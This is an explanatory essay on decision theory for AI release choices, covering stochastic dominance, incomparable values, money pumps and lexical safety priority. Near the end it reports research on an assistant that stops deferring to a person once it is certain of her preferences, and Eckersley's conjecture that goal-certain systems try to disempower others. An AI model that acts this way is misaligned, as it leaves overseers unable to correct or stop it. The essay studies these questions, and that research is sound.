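An option has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if its chance of a result at or below each level is no higher than the other's. Here this means comparing the two options' worst results, then their middle results, then their best. X dominates Y, even though Y does better in state 1. So anyone who prefers blocking more to blocking less should expect at least as much utility from X as from Y, whatever their exact utilities.

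X does not dominate Z in this sense, because Z's best result is higher. *Second-order stochastic dominance* requires agreement only among people who are also averse to risk. It compares running totals of the results, added from the worst upwards, which are 70, 150 and 240 for X and 65, 130 and 225 for Z. X's total is higher at every step, so all of these people should prefer X. *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (2026) calls the move from the first order to the second a large jump, and uses orders in between.

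With several criteria, looking at each one separately is not enough. In this example, each option has two equally likely outcomes:

| Option | Outcome 1 (safety, privacy) | Outcome 2 (safety, privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9 |
| W | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 |

V dominates W on safety and on privacy when each is considered separately, but a company that needs at least 0.7 on both at once gets this half the time from W and never from V. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of dominance that accounts for this. One option dominates another if each of its outcomes can be paired with an equally likely outcome of the other, and is at least as good on every criterion in every pair. V does not dominate W under this definition because neither of V's outcomes matches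 W's outcome of 0.8 on both criteria.

### Ranking outcomes and the differences between them

First-order dominance uses only the order of results, so it discards information when differences in score do mean something. Jansen and colleagues keep that information for the criteria that have it. Suppose speed has a *cardinal* score, on which a gain of 0.4 is twice a gain of 0.2. Explainability has only an *ordinal* label, such as poor, fair, good or excellent, with no fixed distance between labels. They combine the two in a *preference system*, which consists of two rankings:

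- The first ranks outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every criterion.
- The second ranks improvements. One improvement is at least as large as another if it gains at least as much on every cardinal criterion and its ordinal labels start no higher and end no lower.

For example, raising speed from 0.2 to 0.6 and explainability from poor to excellent is a larger improvement than raising speed from 0.5 to 0.7 and explainability from fair to good. If speed stays the same, the system does not rank a step in explainability from poor to fair against a step from good to excellent.

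A utility function is admissible if it respects both rankings and runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Option X dominates option Y if

*E(utility of X) ≥ E(utility of Y) for every admissible utility function and every probability distribution in the credal set*

The utilities and probabilities do not have to be exact, but the condition is hard to meet. When all the criteria are cardinal, every weighted sum with positive weights is an admissible function, so A, B and C would all remain in the release example.

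Jansen and colleagues add a threshold, δ, so that the order can rank more pairs of options. Every strictly better outcome must be worth at least δ more, and every strictly larger improvement must exceed the smaller one by at least δ. Raising δ excludes some utility functions, so more options may dominate others, but if δ is too high, none meets both conditions.

A computer can check the condition without trying every function. It treats the utility of each possible outcome as an unknown number and solves a *linear program*, a search for the smallest or largest value of a sum under limits that are themselves sums. To test whether X dominates Y:

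1. Set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and of the best to 1.
2. Write each ranking as an inequality, with the gaps that δ requires.
3. Find the admissible utilities that make X's expected utility minus Y's as small as possible.
4. Repeat this for each corner of the credal set, meaning each distribution in it that is not a mixture of others.

X dominates Y if the smallest difference, X minus Y, is at least 0. Only the corners need checking because every other distribution in the set is a mixture of them.

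A case with three outcomes shows how δ affects dominance. X gives a middling outcome for certain, while Y gives the best outcome with probability 0.2 and the worst with probability 0.8. If the middling outcome has utility *v*, X's expected utility minus Y's is *v* − 0.2. With δ at 0, *v* could be close to 0, so X does not dominate. With δ at 0.3, each step up must be worth at least 0.3, so *v* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the smallest difference is 0.1, and X dominates. The highest possible δ here is 0.5, which requires *v* to be exactly 0.5. Because δ can determine whether X dominates, choosing it is a judgement about values.

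### An example with six algorithms

Jansen and colleagues demonstrate the method with invented scores for six algorithms in five states. Each cell gives speed, performance and explainability, in that order. Speed and performance are cardinal, while the explainability numbers are only labels.

| Algorithm | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 / 0.71 / 0.7 | 0.86 / 0.88 / 1.0 | 0.68 / 0.82 / 0.8 | 0.72 / 0.90 / 0.6 | 0.56 / 0.91 / 0.9 |
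| 2 | 0.64 / 0.52 / 0.5 | 0.82 / 0.67 / 0.8 | 0.62 / 0.68 / 0.6 | 0.93 / 0.72 / 0.5 | 0.68 / 0.88 / 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.60 / 0.56 / 0.5 | 0.66 / 0.45 / 0.4 | 0.62 / 0.81 / 0.6 | 0.73 / 0.83 / 0.4 | 0.58 / 0.47 / 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.75 / 0.36 / 0.7 | 0.66 / 0.12 / 0.4 | 0.97 / 0.54 / 0.7 | 0.83 / 0.60 / 0.7 | 0.64 / 0.17 / 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.33 / 0.79 / 0.6 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.2 | 0.53 / 0.47 / 0.2 | 0.38 / 0.68 / 0.3 | 0.44 / 0.46 / 0.3 |
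| 6 | 0.00 / 0.14 / 0.1 | 0.21 / 0.58 / 0.2 | 0.56 / 0.30 / 0.4 | 0.12 / 0.66 / 0.3 | 0.72 / 0.29 / 0.2 |

Nobody knows the exact probabilities of the five states, but state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, state 2 is at least as likely as state 3, and so on. The credal set has five corners. At the first, state 1 is certain. At the second, states 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2, and the pattern continues until all five states are equally likely.

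Pareto dominance, applied to every criterion in every state, rejects no algorithm. Algorithm 6 is poor almost everywhere, but it survives because it is the fastest in state 5. The new order makes use of the fact that state 5 has a probability of at most 0.2. These are the algorithms that no other dominates:

| Rule | Algorithms that remain |
|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| New order, δ = 0 | 1, 2, 4 |
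| New order, δ at half its maximum | 1, 4 |
| New order, δ at its maximum | 1 |

Only at the highest threshold does one algorithm, number 1, dominate all the others.

The second row does not seem to fit the printed scores. If state 1 is certain and performance has nearly all the weight, algorithm 5 is the best of the six, with 0.79 against 0.71 for algorithm 1. By the stated rule it should then remain when δ is 0, so either a score or the result probably contains an error. The example still shows that partial knowledge of the probabilities can remove options that Pareto dominance keeps, since algorithm 6 drops out. How many more options drop out depends on δ, which the data do not determine.

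### Comparing real models by dominance

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, apply the order to eight classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases into groups. They used 16 data sets in place of states and three cardinal measures of quality. With δ at 0, gradient boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, ranked best. Ordinary first-order dominance, which treats the same measures as ordinal, could rank only two pairs of classifiers. The new order left two pairs unranked even at the largest possible δ.

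Sixteen data sets are a small sample, so some of this could be luck. The researchers tested this by pooling the scores of each pair of classifiers, reassigning them at random 1,000 times and solving the linear program again each time. With δ at 0, no result was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With δ at 0.00001, they reported that every other classifier was significantly better than a single decision tree, and that gradient boosted trees were significantly better than four others as well. This tiny threshold doesn't change the order in the sample, but it lets the test distinguish strong dominance from weak. Several of these results exceeded those from 99.7 or 99.8 per cent of the random reassignments. A strict (Bonferroni) correction for all 56 comparisons would require about 99.9 per cent, so these results are less certain than reported.

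The calculation also gets heavy. In the worst case, doubling the number of distinct outcomes multiplies the number of constraints by 16.

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) use dominance to rank language models by their risk of failing badly. They compared 12 models on eight automatic measures of how well their answers followed instructions, using 5,000 test cases. Strict dominance is rare in such data, so they allow small violations. They take the gaps between two models' sorted results, square them, and calculate what share of the total comes from gaps that violate dominance. For filters X and Z the gaps are 5, 15 and −5, so the share is 25 / 275, or about 9 per cent. X would count as almost dominating Z under a limit of 25 per cent but not under 8 per cent.

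The model Flan-T5 came close to last in nearly all the dominance rankings but sixth by *mean win rate*, a common measure of how often a model beats the others. Mean win rate doesn't account for how bad a model's worst answers are, so a model can rank well despite the failures a company most wants to know about. In a second test, five models each completed about 20,000 prompts ten times. MosaicML's MPT 30b ranked least toxic, and the largest Llama 2 model ranked below the two smaller ones. Rating each completion together with its prompt moved Falcon 40b from fourth to second.

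Nitsure and colleagues combine the measures into one score with fixed weights before testing for dominance. Their method therefore suits a company that has settled its weights but not its attitude to risk. Rioux and colleagues avoid that step by comparing all the measures together. In a test with 12 models and nine measures, their ranking agreed more closely with ChatGPT's ratings of the models' answers than the rankings from two single-score methods did. ChatGPT's ratings are a convenient substitute for human judgement, but agreement with them doesn't show that a ranking predicts harm.

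Both studies turn the pairwise results into a single ranking using a *Borda count*, which awards points for position. Adding an option to the list can then reverse the order of two others, whereas it never affects whether one stochastically dominates the other. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, one classifier beats another on three of five data sets and leads by 8 points to 7. A third classifier then joins, beating both on those three data sets and coming between them on the other two. The first classifier now trails the second by 8 points to 9, although the results of the original two have not changed.

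Another way to combine criteria is majority voting, with each criterion counting as one vote. Majority votes can form a cycle in which each option loses to another, but *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports many realistic cases in which they rank models consistently. They also rank the releases consistently. A beats each of B and C on two of the three criteria, and C beats B on two of the three, so the order is A, C, B. But voting ignores the size of each lead and the importance of each criterion. It puts B last, although only about 1 per cent of the weights that follow the directors' order would put B there.

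### Whether a list of options is a decision

A director who asked which release to choose and got all three back would be right to object if the company treated that list as its answer. Jansen and colleagues distinguish the options that are best from those that the information gives no grounds to reject, and a list of undominated options identifies only the second kind.

A method that always picks a single best option can add preferences that nobody holds. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment about a polluted beach, where a full clean-up would cost $750,000 a year and a partial one $250,000. When researchers asked people to choose between the two, 48 per cent chose the full clean-up. Another group named the cost at which the two programmes would be equally good, and their answers implied that only 12 per cent preferred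 the full clean-up. The two questions should give the same result. If the directors' weights would change as much with the wording of the question, B's lead of 0.010 over C under one set of weights is not a good reason to choose B.

This supports leaving some pairs unranked, but it doesn't help a company that has to act. Waiting is also a choice, and it denies the system's benefits to people who would have used it. The list is most useful if it leads to better questions. In the release example, one answer about exchanging benefit for misuse safety was enough to eliminate A, so the company should ask that question before it seeks more precise weights. Cailloux and Destercke also mention a proposal to treat two options as truly unranked when a person would pay a little to postpone the choice. A company could apply this test by asking what would be lost in a month's delay and whether anything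 it could learn in that month would change its mind. Some pairs may remain unranked whatever it learns.

If several releases are left when time runs out, an executive might pick the one she wanted from the start and say that the analysis hadn't ruled it out, even though the same would be true of the others. Publishing the list of releases that were left, along with the reason for the final choice, would let outsiders judge that reason.

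## When safety values have no common scale

A director who can't rank open release (A) against monitored and filtered release (B) may not have worked out how much privacy she would give up for more misuse safety. Or she may have thought about it for weeks and concluded that no trade-off rate between privacy and misuse safety is right. Dominance methods leave A and B unranked in both cases, but her next step should be different in each.

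Suppose there are only two candidate sets of weights, both from earlier sections. With 0.7 for misuse safety, 0.1 for privacy and 0.2 for benefit, A scores 0.794 and B 0.816. With 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, A scores 0.840 and B 0.760. If one set is correct and she thinks each is equally likely to be, she can average each option's scores. That gives A 0.817 and B 0.788, so she should choose A, and it may be worth learning more about the weights. If neither set is more correct than the other, the average doesn't estimate anything, and she can't find the missing rate through further study.

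*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student to illustrate values with no exchange rate between them. The student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his mother. In Wang's view, the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how his mother would fare.

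Two values can differ in kind and still have a common scale. A shopper who is exactly indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges has an exchange rate of 2 apples to 3 oranges. Lacking a common scale is also different from one value being infinitely more important than another, which the next section covers.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both used a short argument that two options can be neither better, worse nor equal. For the releases it goes as follows:

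1. The director has studied A and B and prefers neither.
2. Engineers raise A's privacy score from 0.9 to 0.95 and change nothing else. She prefers this version, A+, to A.
3. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than something exactly as good as B.
4. She does not prefer A+ to B.
5. So A and B are not equally good to her.

The argument rules out a tie, but a rate could still exist without her knowing it. Someone who can't tell whether A is better than B usually can't tell whether A+ is better than B either. The example of Sartre's student doesn't settle the matter, because in Wang's version he knows the facts but may still not know the rate. *Epistemicists* hold that such choices are hard only because people don't know the rate. Wang calls this a minority position and disagrees with it, but doesn't argue against it.

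The director's hypothetical choices, rather than her statements, give some evidence of how she compares the releases. If she believes in a correct rate, averages over her guesses about it and finds A and B exactly equal, she should choose A+ over B. If no small improvement to either release would settle her choice, she is probably not averaging over guesses. Even then, this is evidence only about her state of mind. *Hard Choices Made Harder* distinguishes ambivalence, which is a state of mind, from any relation between the values of the options themselves.

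### Parity or vagueness

Chang thinks there is such a relation and calls it *parity*. Options are on a par when they are comparable and close in overall value, but so different in kind that none of "better", "worse" and "equal" describes them.

Chang's argument for comparability starts with an open release of a model that barely works, which everyone would rank below B. A series of small improvements then turns it into A. She finds it implausible that any one of these improvements could turn a pair that people can compare into a pair that they can't. She concludes that A and B must be comparable, and that if none of the usual three relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

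Critics answer that this reasoning has the same form as an ancient paradox about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. The paradox arises because "heap" is vague, and "better than" may be vague too. On this reading, A is better than B under some reasonable ways of making "better" precise and worse under others. A is still either better than B, worse or equally good, because that holds under all of them, but which of the three is true is indeterminate.

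John Broome defends the vague reading with an argument about the edges of the disputed zone. If some versions of A were neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal, the boundary between them and the clearly better versions would surely be blurred. For a version on that boundary, it is false that B is better, but not false that the version is better. Broome thinks it follows that the version is better, so the boundary must be sharp. Because a sharp boundary is hard to believe in, he concludes that the whole zone is vague. Other philosophers dispute the step from "not false" to "true".

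The two readings differ in practice over whether an arbitrary choice is acceptable. It is acceptable in cases of vagueness, as when legislators set the age of adulthood at 18 though they could have chosen another number. Chang argues that an arbitrary choice between options on a par is never fully appropriate, so the chooser has to commit herself to one of them. Wang accepts this for Sartre's student but not for small matters, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. A release that affects millions of people is closer to the student's case. On either reading, the company would be making a decision and should not present it as a measurement by its analysts.

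### Several people with different values

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) extend Chang's idea from one person to everyone with a stake in an AI system. They argue that "safe" is a vague word, and that developers adopt one of three views of vagueness without noticing. Each view leads developers to look for a different kind of feedback.

| View of where "safe" ends | Feedback that developers then look for |
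|---|---|
| A sharp boundary exists, but nobody knows it yet | Observed behaviour, from which a system learns people's preferences |
| The world contains no boundary to find | Refusal, when people reject a system as unsuitable |
| Each community sets the boundary by how it uses the word | Equitable outcomes, measured against agreed standards |

Dobbe and colleagues find gaps in all three kinds of feedback. Behaviour can be hard to observe, and observing it may require surveillance. Refusal can stop a bad system without showing what a better one would look like. Standards may leave the difficult part to the developer, as the European Commission's 2021 proposal for AI regulation did when it let providers choose the technical solutions. Dobbe and colleagues recommend that developers keep channels open for all three, and for dissent, from a system's first specification through to its use. The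 hospitals and banks that would not accept Anthropic's data retention were giving feedback through refusal.

The idea changes when it is extended to groups, though. Two directors may disagree about a release even if each has an exact trade-off rate. They need a vote or a bargain, but neither faces a hard choice in Chang's sense. Wang describes the reverse case, in which all the experts agree, with certainty, that no single set of weights is correct. Deliberation could resolve the directors' dispute, but it wouldn't rank the experts' options, because the experts already agree.

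### A set of utility functions

Decision theorists can represent incomplete preferences. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped *completeness*, the assumption that a rational person can rank every pair of options or call them equal. He showed that a single utility function can still give the higher number to the preferred option in every pair where the person has a preference. But the function also gives numbers to options the person hasn't ranked against each other, so a reader can't tell from the numbers alone whether the person prefers one option to another.

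Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this in 2004 by using a set of functions:

*X is at least as good as Y exactly when E(u(X)) ≥ E(u(Y)) for every u in the set*

Here *E* is the expected value. Such a set exists if the preferences are transitive, independent and continuous. Preferences are *independent* if someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a half chance of X to a half chance of Y when the other half is the same in both. They are *continuous* if a ranking that holds throughout a series of gambles also holds for the gamble the series approaches.

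Suppose the director's set contains the two weighted scores above. Release to vetted users (C) scores 0.806 and 0.700, so B is better than C under both, and she prefers B. A is unranked against both B and C. "Unranked" therefore differs from "equal", because if A were exactly as good as C, B would be better than A.

The set also shows how large an improvement must be to produce a ranking. In the example, open release causes $22.4 million of expected damage a year. Cutting that by $2 million would leave A and B unranked, but cutting it by $3 million would put A ahead under both functions.

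Wang borrows an interpretation from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the functions to jurors. Each juror has a ranking that a reasonable person could hold, and the person the functions represent prefers whatever all the jurors prefer. A defender of vagueness could instead read the functions as ways of making "better" precise, and an epistemicist could read them as candidates for the unknown truth. The mathematics is the same under all three readings, so it can't be used to choose between them.

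### Conflicting principles in an objective

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives a separate reason for leaving some comparisons open. Philosophers have found sets of principles that each look hard to reject and that no complete ranking can satisfy together. One example, from Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns populations:

1. Start with a group of very happy people. Make them happier still, and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This seems no worse.
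2. Replace this mixture with an equally large population in which everyone is equally well off, at a level slightly above that of the people who were added. This also seems no worse.
3. Raise everyone's welfare slightly. This is better.
4. The result is a huge population of lives barely worth living. It should be better than the first group, yet most people think that some very happy population is at least as good as any population like this.

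One response is to give up a principle. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while people disagree about which principle to give up. He suggests two kinds of objective that avoid the choice. The system could leave some comparisons open, which matches the missing rate, or it could hold probabilities over complete rankings, which matches the unknown rate.

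Whether the system leaves comparisons open or assigns probabilities to complete rankings, it must keep a minimum amount of doubt. If it leaves only one comparison in the cycle open, the other three settle it by transitivity, so it has to leave at least two open. If it uses probabilities, the four principles' probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, because every complete ranking violates at least one principle. At least one of those probabilities is therefore 25 per cent or more. With *n* principles in a cycle, at least one has a probability of violation of 1/*n* or more.

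Eckersley acknowledges that a system has no ideal response to an open comparison. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the options as equal or do research to break the deadlock. Probabilities allow a more definite rule, such as taking the action most likely to be best if it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain goals mostly won't.

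### Two boxes and a dollar

So far the director has compared releases without considering how an unranked pair affects a gamble. Hare (2010) raised that problem with a puzzle in *Take the sugar*. Someone can't rank two prizes. A fair coin decides which prize goes into the left box and which into the right, and she doesn't see the result. The left box also gets a dollar. Which box should she take?

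Averaging over the two ways the coin can land favours the left box. Either box is equally likely to hold either prize, and the left one adds a dollar whichever it is. For every utility function *u* in her set,

*½u(first prize + $1) + ½u(second prize + $1) > ½u(first prize) + ½u(second prize)*

because each term on the left is larger than the matching term on the right.

Reasoning state by state does not give this result. If the coin landed heads, the left box holds the first prize and a dollar, and the right box holds the second prize. She has no preference between these, because an extra dollar is too little to make her prefer one prize to the other. If it landed tails, the prizes are swapped but the dollar is still in the left box, and again she has no preference. She already knows that she would not prefer the left box if she learned how the coin landed, so it is unclear why she must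 prefer it before she learns.

The company could face the same problem. Suppose it must sign with one of two cloud providers, North or South. A regulator will require exactly one of them to monitor and filter everything it hosts, and each is equally likely to be the one. A launch on the monitored provider gives the outcome of B, and a launch on the other gives the outcome of A. North also has better encryption, which adds 0.05 to privacy in either case. The scores under the two sets of weights are:

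| Provider | If North must monitor | If South must monitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.821 / 0.770 | 0.799 / 0.850 | 0.810 / 0.810 |
| South | 0.794 / 0.840 | 0.816 / 0.760 | 0.805 / 0.800 |

In each state, one set of weights favours North and the other favours South, so neither North nor South ranks above the other. But averaged across the states, North scores higher under both sets.

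The table suggests where the argument for South goes wrong. The director can find South at least as good in both states only by using the second set of weights if North must monitor and the first set if South must. No single set supports South on average. A defender of state-by-state reasoning can reply that if no set is correct, the director need not use the same one in both states. That position is consistent, but it works out badly for a company that faces many such choices. If the company signed a hundred independent contracts of this kind and always chose South, it would end up with about the same mix of monitored and open launches as if it had always chosen North, but without the better encryption on any of them.

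Hare calls the averaging rule *prospectism*. It permits an option if at least one utility function in the set gives it the highest expected utility, so here it permits only North. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops the puzzle into an impossibility result, showing that no decision theory for ambivalent people can satisfy a few constraints together, though each is plausible alone. The state-by-state principle has intuitive support, so anyone who takes the dollar has to explain why that intuition is mistaken.

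### Money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves her worse off than before. The standard argument that rational preferences must be complete is that incomplete preferences can expose a person to money pumps. The earlier example of switching away from open release and back used an uncertain *p*, but the same problem can arise when trade-off rates are missing. Since B is unranked against both A+ and A, the company could switch from A+ to B and then from B to A, and end up with less privacy than it started with.

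Someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers B to A+, A to B and A+ to A, wants each trade and will pay for it, whereas incomplete preferences only permit the trades. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, nevertheless objects that Hare's rule allows a person to make a series of choices that she knows beforehand will end in a sure loss. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) responds with a stricter rule, based on all the consistent ways of filling in the missing rankings, that is meant to avoid this objection.

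Other replies keep the preferences the same and change how people act on them. Truman Bewley proposed keeping the status quo unless something else is better under every function in the set. The company would then never switch from A+ to B. But a company that started with B would never switch to A+, so two companies with the same values could keep different releases forever because they started with different ones.

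A company could also keep a record of the options it has turned down and refuse anything worse than one of them. It could switch from A+ to B, but not then from B to A, because A is worse than A+. This prevents the money pump and still lets the company change course. Critics object that past choices shouldn't affect what is rational now, and a company with no history could indeed choose A where this one can't. But people who honour earlier decisions accept that all the time, and a written record takes little effort to keep. Money pumps are a good argument for keeping a record but a weaker argument that a trade-off rate must exist, because a person can avoid every loss in these examples without such a rate.

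### Whether choosing brings the scale back

Suppose the company says that safety and privacy have no common scale, then picks B from its undominated releases. An economist could point out that the company gave up 0.5 of privacy and 0.2 of benefit for 0.16 of expected misuse safety. If benefit counts twice as much as privacy, this makes sense only if misuse safety counts at least 5.6 times as much as privacy, so the choice implies an exchange rate that the company said didn't exist.

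A single choice only limits what the company's weights could be, and many sets of weights fit within that limit. The company may also have picked B for a reason outside the criteria, for example because the board voted for it or because B was the easiest release to reverse. Each further choice adds another limit. If no set of weights satisfies them all, the company is probably giving up more than it needs to; otherwise, it is behaving as if it had a rate for trading one criterion against another. Suppose it accepts a privacy loss of 0.5 on one product to gain 0.16 of safety, but refuses a privacy loss of 0.2 on another product for the same gain. Reversing both decisions would produce as much safety with less than half the privacy loss. Public bodies that refuse to put a price on lives face the same criticism.

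The waste is real only if privacy losses on the two products can be added together. If one product serves hospital patients and the other serves gamers, the company could reasonably deny that they can. If the products and users are alike, it is hard to see how the company could answer the charge of waste.

Wang describes a study of liver transplants that strengthens the economist's case. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues used American records to simulate hundreds of ways to allocate donated livers. They plotted the results for deaths, differences between regions and transport distance, and left the choice among undominated policies to policymakers. One such policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Anyone who adopts it has decided how much urgency makes up for a given distance, and the same rate applies to every liver.

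A company can approve a single release without stating the rate at which it trades danger against usefulness, but a filter that decides on millions of requests needs a fixed rate. The economist is right that repeated decisions require one, but this doesn't show that the rate existed before somebody adopted it, or that a different one would have been a mistake.

### Systems that miss hard choices

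Wang argues that AI systems built to optimise can't recognise a hard choice. If engineers combine the criteria into one weighted score, the system always finds a winner or a tie. If the system lists the undominated options instead, it doesn't separate hard choices from ties and easy choices. Two baskets of fruit may be undominated because the shopper can't rank them or because she likes them equally. An option that prevents a catastrophe and one that provides a slice of cake are also both undominated if cake is a criterion, even though the choice between them is easy.

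Language models can generate statements that a choice is hard, such as one between the seafood in Lisbon and the architecture in Barcelona. Wang regards such a statement as a prediction of what people would say, since the model has no stake in either option. Whether the statement is only a prediction matters less to someone who just wants a warning. But Wang also doubts that such predictions could be made reliable, because records of what people chose rarely show whether they had a preference, were indifferent or picked at random.

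Wang proposes an ensemble of scoring models with slightly different weights, which acts only when they all agree. With the two sets of weights above, it would choose B over C and report the choice between A and B as hard. Small improvements wouldn't change that report, as the small-improvement argument requires. Wang hasn't built or tested the system. Its reports would depend on which weights the engineers allowed. If they allowed only weights for misuse safety from 0.66 to 0.70, with the other two weights interpolated linearly between the two sets, B would beat A under all of them and the system wouldn't report the choice as hard. The engineers would have settled the hard choice by setting that range, perhaps without knowing that there was one.

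A system that detects a hard choice still needs a way to resolve it. In a self-driving car, handing every hard choice to a person would defeat the purpose and could be dangerous. Picking at random is quick but seems wrong when much is at stake. People sometimes resolve hard choices by changing what they care about, and Wang warns that a system able to do the same could drift away from its users' goals. For the release of a model, which takes weeks and happens a few times a year, leaving the decision to people is easily the best of the three options.

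### What forced choices teach a system

Companies train language models partly on human comparisons. The model writes two answers, a person picks the better one, and a second model learns to predict these choices. Often the person can't answer that neither is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that forcing a choice can make a rational person appear irrational to the system, which affects whether the system will accept her supervision.

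"The Off-Switch Game" studies an assistant that wants only what a person wants, but must learn what that is from her choices. It can carry out its proposal, keep the status quo, or defer to her by asking whether to proceed. Suppose it is certain that its proposal is worth 1 to her and the status quo 0. If she would wrongly reject the proposal one time in ten, asking is worth 0.9 on average and acting is worth 1, so it acts without asking. An assistant with this certainty would defer only if she never made mistakes. Suppose instead that it thinks the proposal is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and she still errs one time in ten. Acting is then worth 0 on average and asking is worth 0.4, so it asks.

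The proof then gives the person two utility functions and no fixed rate between them. When someone forces her to choose, she mixes the two, and the share she gives to each varies a little from one occasion to the next. The probability that she picks option *x* over option *y* is then approximately

*Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|] )*

where *d₁* and *d₂* are *x*'s leads over *y* under the two functions, *t* is the average share of the first function, *τ* is the standard deviation of that share, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

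Let the two functions be the director's two sets of weights. A's lead over B is −0.022 under the first set and 0.080 under the second. Suppose the share she gives the first set averages 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. She then picks A over B about 72 per cent of the time, and B over C practically every time. Her choices are consistent wherever the two functions agree. But an assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her inconsistency about A and B as error. If it is also certain about her utility, it will stop deferring to her.

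If a rational person may report that two options are incomparable, deferring to her is never worse than the assistant's other actions, whether or not the assistant is certain of what she wants. The result from Benavoli and colleagues supports the claim that an assistant with no uncertainty about what the person wants won't defer to someone who seems to make mistakes. This is narrower than their conclusion that current training on human preferences is "flawed from the start". An assistant that keeps track of its uncertainty may or may not defer, depending on whether it expects a better outcome from asking than from deciding alone. In their 1,000 simulations of people who made random errors, a learner that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while learners that kept a range of estimates sometimes did. When the person really makes mistakes and the assistant is certain, deferring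 is always worse than some other action, even if she can reply "incomparable".

Collecting such replies would be difficult too. Wang points out that people would have to think carefully to distinguish "I can't rank these" from "I like them equally" and "I'm not sure", and that leaving the task to a few experts would make the data less representative. The small-improvement argument suggests a simpler question. Someone who has just declined to choose between two answers could see them again with one slightly improved. If she now picks the improved answer, the two were probably about equal to her. If she still declines, that is some evidence that she either can't rank them or doesn't know how to, and the system should treat neither answer as her preference. Each such pair would need a second comparison, so a company would probably reserve this for questions where a wrong guess about people's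 values would do serious harm.

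## Giving one safety criterion absolute priority

A company that can't find an acceptable rate for trading safety against benefit could refuse to trade them at all. Under *lexical priority* (computer scientists usually say "lexicographic"), any gain on the first criterion outweighs every gain on the later ones. The name comes from dictionaries, where words are ordered by their second letter only if their first letters match.

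If misuse safety comes first in the example, release to vetted users (C) wins for every *p* because it has the highest expected misuse safety. The company needs neither weights nor an estimate of *p*. If privacy or benefit comes first, open release (A) wins for every *p* too. Monitored and filtered release (B) came first under several earlier methods, but it cannot win under any order here because it isn't the best on any single criterion. Later criteria count only when two releases tie exactly on the first one, which never happens in this example.

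### The axiom that lexical priority drops

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that expected utility represents a person's preferences among gambles exactly when those preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and *continuity*. Continuity, also known as the Archimedean axiom, requires that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.

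Suppose X is a safe release with a benefit of 0.8, Y is a safe release with a benefit of 0.3, and Z is a catastrophic attack. Continuity requires that there be some probability, perhaps one in a trillion, at which a decision-maker is indifferent between Y and a gamble that yields Z with that probability and X otherwise. Someone who gives safety lexical priority violates continuity. She prefers the gamble if the probability of an attack is zero and Y if it is any higher, so she is not indifferent at any probability.

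Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state this attitude as an axiom called "Safety First". It assumes a critically unsafe outcome so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every gamble without it. They build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Hausner showed that people who meet the other three conditions still maximise expected utility, but their utilities are lists of numbers that they compare in order. His theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough if there is one unsafe outcome and continuity holds among the safe ones:

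*u(safe outcome) = (0, v)* and *u(unsafe outcome) = (−1, 0)*

Here *v* is the ordinary utility of the safe outcome. A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a *v* of 0.8 otherwise has an expected utility of (−0.01, 0.792). If the chance of disaster is 0.9 per cent and *v* is 0.3, the expected utility is (−0.009, 0.297), which is better because −0.009 is higher than −0.01.

For a short list of options, a single score that weights misuse safety heavily enough gives the same ranking as absolute priority. At *p* = 0.2, C beats B by 0.10 on misuse safety and loses by 0.5 on benefit, so C comes first if the weight on misuse safety is more than five times the weight on benefit. If another release came closer to C on misuse safety, the company would need a larger ratio. No single score works for every possible pair, because each level of misuse safety would need a separate stretch of the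 number line to hold all the levels of benefit. Each stretch would contain a different fraction. Fractions can be listed one by one, but the levels between 0 and 1 can't, so there are too many levels for each to have its own stretch.

### Priority over a series of decisions

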